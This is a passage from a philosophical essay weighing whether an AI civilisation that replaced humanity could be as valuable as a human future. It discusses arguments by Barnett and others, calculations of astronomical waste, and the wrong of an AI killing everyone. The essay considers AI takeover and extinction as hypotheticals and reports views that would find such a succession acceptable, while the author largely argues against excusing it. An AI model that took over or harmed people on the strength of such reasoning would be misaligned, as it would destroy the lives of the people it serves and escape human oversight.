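The second case depends on how many conscious minds there would be and how they would feel. Suppose a conscious AI used a millionth of its resources to run happy minds like its own and the rest to make paperclips. Its future would hold a millionth of the happiness it could have. Barnett would answer that people might waste most of their resources too. If people used only a thousandth of theirs on happy minds, the AI's future would be worth a thousandth of ours.

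The AI's minds might not be happy, either, and a galaxy full of minds working in fear could be worse than an empty one. Barnett's readers also argued that AIs would probably spend far more time working than enjoying the results, and that fear and stress might make them work better.

Barnett thinks something closer to the third case is realistic, because companies train AI largely on human writing. He concedes that an AI can learn human ideas without sharing human preferences. An AI that knows thousands of poems about grief may not feel grief itself, and its training would lead it to write about feelings whether or not it had them.

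If AIs had killed everyone, that would also be evidence about which parts of human culture they had absorbed. That evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because human societies have committed genocide and still produced great music and science.

But if these AIs really were conscious, happy and curious, then on the total view their future could be as good as ours or better. Some people would still mind. *Why I am not a successionist* defends preferring a future in which our actual descendants slowly settle other planets, even if AIs would spread faster and create more value.

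Barnett considers this kind of preference speciesist. In his post *The standard case for delaying AI*, he suspects that it is the real reason many people want to delay AI. In the comments, he suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in their arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. The comparison works well against people who claim to be impartial, but less well against those who admit they aren't, since most parents favour their own children without thinking that other children matter less.

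### The wrong of killing everyone

The value of an AI civilisation doesn't settle whether it would be acceptable for AI to kill the people already here. If someone murdered a family in their sleep and gave the house to a larger, happier family, the new family's happiness wouldn't excuse the murders, especially if the murderer could have built the new family another house.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Sutton has asked an audience whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all. But in his interview with Patel, he said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. An extinction that an AI brought about by force could not meet this condition.

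Barnett agrees that killing everyone would be terrible, but says it wouldn't be far worse than everyone now alive dying over the next several decades, which will happen anyway. This seems to understate the difference. If people have 40 years left on average, as in Bostrom's model, killing them all now would take away about 330 billion years of life. They would also lose the chance to see their children grow up.

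Even someone who expects AI successors to be wonderful has little reason to accept the killing. People could create such successors later, after working out which kinds of AI are conscious and what they want. If the future lasts a billion years, waiting a century uses up a ten-millionth of it. Barnett doubts that a delay would have a lasting effect on what the successors are like. If he is right, waiting would neither improve nor harm the far future much.

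### What this does to the finish-the-job argument

If an AI's future has value, we have to subtract that value from the loss caused by human extinction. Suppose humanity would otherwise have had the 10,000 trillion future lives that Bostrom estimates for a billion years on Earth. The table shows the loss under different assumptions about the value of the AI's future.

| Value of the AI's future compared with humanity's | Loss of future value, measured in human lives | People killed |
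|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 trillion | 8.3 billion |
| A quarter | 7,500 trillion | 8.3 billion |
| Nine-tenths | 1,000 trillion | 8.3 billion |
| Equal | None | 8.3 billion |
| A tenth more | A gain of 1,000 trillion | 8.3 billion |

A fairly valuable AI civilisation would make little difference to the astronomical waste argument. The loss of our future would still outweigh the deaths unless the AI's future were worth more than 99.9999 per cent of ours. That threshold would be lower if, as Thorstad argues, humanity is unlikely to last anything like a billion years.

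A better reply, from Barnett, is that nobody knows whether the AI's future would be worth more or less than ours, so we should suspend judgement until there is evidence. In that case, a total utilitarian can't say whether replacement would be an astronomical loss or gain, and the huge numbers don't settle which. But we know that humans are conscious, and we don't know this about any AI. That is some reason to expect less value from the AI's future, though not a decisive one if AIs might also be much happier than we are.

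If a future run by AI were as good as one run by humans, the last survivors would matter less. Killing the last 5,000 people would add 5,000 deaths and end the species, but the stars' resources would still be put to good use. The survival of those people could save an astronomical amount of value only if the AI's future would be much worse than ours and they had some chance of regaining control of it.

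Even if a future run by machines is not a lost one, the 8.3 billion people in the right-hand column still die. Barnett accepts that their deaths are a reason for some caution. He would delay AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to lower it by one. About 170,000 people die each day, so even if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to at most 62 million more deaths, while lowering the risk by ten points would save an average of 830 million lives. A decade's delay could lead to up to 620 million more deaths, while lowering the risk by one point would save an average of 83 million lives.

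How much risk people should accept for their own sake also depends on what they would gain. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which the promise of enormous wealth can justify a one in three chance of extinction. But if each extra dollar matters much less to people as they grow richer, the acceptable risk is far lower, unless AI would also help them live much longer.
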